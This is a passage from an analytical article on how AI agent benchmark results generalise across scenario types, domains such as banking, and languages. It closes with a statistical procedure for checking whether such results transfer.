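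The ranking of models also changes between types of scenario. OAI-5.5 is best at applying a hard rule over a preference but second to last at noticing that a plan no longer makes sense. Kimi-K3 is best on failing plans and worst on hard rules. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between these two types is about −0.17, so doing well on one barely predicts doing well on the other. The correlation between growing requests and failing plans is 0.67, possibly because both usually require the model to stop and question the whole project.

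TurnFlow's scenarios also belong to nine domains of everyday life, such as food, travel and careers, but scores by domain would be misleading because each domain has a different mix of scenario types. Of the 88 food scenarios, 81 are about tracking constraints, while 72 of the 93 career scenarios are about a plan that no longer makes sense. Even if the subject made no difference, the average model would pass about 89% of the food scenarios and 30% of the career ones because of this mix.

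VoiceAgentEval gives every sub-scenario the same five types of customer, so no domain has a larger share of resistant customers than another. Results are still hard to compare across domains, because a sales call and a maintenance notice differ in their goals as well as in their subject.

A revision of TurnFlow gives a rough idea of how rankings change when new scenarios of the same types replace old ones. Chen and colleagues revised or replaced some of the original 490 scenarios before the public release, and five models have results on both versions. ANTH-O-4.6 came first of the five both times. The other four all changed places:

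| Model | Place among the five, original set | Place among the five, revised set |
|---|---|---|
| ANTH-O-4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 5 |
| OAI-5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 |

The scenarios may not be the only reason the scores differ between the two versions, because the models behind the simulated user and the grader also changed. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the differences as improvements. The order of difficulty was more stable, and the growing-request and failing-plan scenarios had the lowest average scores in both versions.

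### A new domain for customer-service agents

Agents' success in airline, retail and telecom service did not carry over to Sierra's banking domain, where the best model at launch passed only about a quarter of the 97 tasks.

Scores for a single model show the same drop. According to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, Aleph Alpha reports that its model Kolibri-1 scored 94.7% in telecom, 76.7% in airline, 69.9% in retail and 38.1% in banking. In Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on the airline tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed, while Sierra measured 37.4% for it in banking. The two GPT-5.5 scores come from different test set-ups, but that could hardly explain a 42-point gap.

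Faulty tasks can also make a domain look hard, as they did in the original airline domain, but they seem less likely to explain the banking scores. Two reviewers who hadn't written the banking tasks checked each one and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. In a sample of 194 conversations, only four contained a mistake by the simulated user that could have made the task impossible.

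The banking domain is hard mainly because it adds a new demand. In the older domains, the agent starts with its policy and tools in front of it. In banking, it starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the bank's internal documents, so the agent can't use one until it has found the right document. Sierra tested how much of the difficulty comes from the search:

| What the agent got | Best success rate |
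|---|---|
| No access to the documents | About 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | About 12% |
| Tools for searching the documents | 25.5% |
| Only the documents needed for the task | 39.7% |

Part of the gap comes from search, since the best score rises by 14 points when the agent doesn't have to look for anything. But even then, agents fail most of the tasks. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit, and the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open. Many agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them. In another, the agent has to find the savings account with the highest interest. Some agents chose an account with an advertised bonus over one whose ordinary rate was higher.

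The ranking also depended on whether the agent had to find the right documents itself. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning ranked first of six model settings when it had to search, but fifth when it was given the documents. Claude 4.5 Opus ranked first with the documents and a close second without them. A company that gives its agent a short policy would therefore choose a different model from one whose agent must search hundreds of documents.

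Sierra designed banking to be harder than the existing domains, so the drop doesn't predict how agents would score in an ordinary new domain, such as hotel bookings. It does show that agents with a high average over three domains can still score poorly in a fourth that requires something new. The best banking score has since doubled, but it is still far below the scores in the older domains.

### The same tasks in other languages

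Banking differs from retail in many ways, so it is hard to say what caused the drop. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) changed only the language. It translated the airline, retail and telecom tasks into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese, and ran three agents three times on each task. Each task's correct final database stayed the same in every language.

The three settings differed in what was translated: only the conversation, only the descriptions of the agent's tools, or everything the agent read, including the policy and the customer records.

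| What was in the other language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (English) | 62% |
| Conversation | 61% |
| Tool descriptions | 55% |
| Everything | 51% |

Agents succeeded almost as often when only the conversation was translated, so a test that translated only the customer's messages would have missed most of the problem. The 55% figure comes from two agents instead of three, so it is less comparable with the others. With everything translated, success ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Chinese.

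The ranking of domains also changed with translation. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best domain in English, at 59%, and its worst in the fully translated setting, at 25%. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest average in both settings, but GPT-5-mini beat it in translated retail, 51% to 48%.

Some of the loss in other languages may come from the test itself. In retail, at least one of the nine attempts succeeded on 95.6% of the tasks in English but on only 82.5% in Indonesian. A few translated tasks might therefore be impossible, although native speakers found only four serious errors in the 1,004 passages they reviewed. The simulated customer also made serious mistakes more often in the other languages. Nguyen and colleagues counted them in 23% to 31% of cases in the fully translated setting, compared with 21% in English.

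English results predicted average success in the other languages well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. They were worse at predicting consistency, measured as the chance of three successes in a row divided by the chance of one. Those correlations ranged from 0.49 for Thai to 0.88 for Chinese. Each correlation is based on only nine points (three agents in three domains), so the exact values mean little. Still, testing an agent in English gives a company some idea of its average success in Thai, but much less of its consistency.

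### A procedure for checking

A team that wants to know whether its results generalise can do most of the work with the calls it has already run:

1. **Publish a score for each domain.** Put every agent's score next to the average of all the agents in that domain, which helps to separate a hard domain from a weak agent.
2. **Report the worst domain.** A company with many loan calls needs to know about a low finance score that the average conceals. The lowest of several uncertain scores tends to be too low, however. If an agent's true score were the same in all six of VoiceAgentEval's domains, its worst measured score would still fall about 0.07 below the average by chance, under the assumptions used above. So the team should run new calls in that domain before drawing conclusions.
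3. **Calculate clustered error bars.** Draw 30 sub-scenarios at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and keep all five customers of each one together. Calculate the difference between two agents on this sample, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the gap. If it includes zero, the data don't show which agent is better.
4. **Leave out one domain at a time and rank the agents again.** If the winner changes, its lead depends on the choice of domains.
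5. **Hold out some sub-scenarios.** Developers adjust prompts until an agent does well on the cases they can see. A second team should write new cases, preferably from new real calls, and run them only once the agent is finished. Holding back a whole domain tests transfer more directly.

TurnFlow's published results are detailed enough to try the fourth step, using its scenario types in place of domains. The table shows ranks among all nine models.

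| Type left out | Kimi-K3 | ANTH-O-4.6 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OAI-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tracking several constraints | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A request that keeps growing | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Constraints that collide | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A hard rule against a preference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A plan that no longer makes sense | 3 | 1 | 4 (tied) | 2 |

Kimi-K3 ranks first because of its results on the two hardest types, and it loses the lead if either is missing. OAI-5.5 can finish anywhere from second to sixth. ANTH-O-4.6 always finishes first or second, so it is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which type of problem will be most common. Someone who worries most about the worst case would choose Kimi-K3, which passes 44.3% of the problems in its weakest type, while no other model passes more than 29.8% in its own.

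A held-out set needs many cases to be useful. If VoiceAgentEval held back six of its 30 sub-scenarios, the difference in scores between the 24 visible and six hidden ones would have a standard error of about 0.05, so only a drop of 0.1 or more would be distinguishable from chance. Such a small set could reveal that an agent fails outside its familiar scripts, but it couldn't confirm that the agent does equally well on visible and hidden sub-scenarios.
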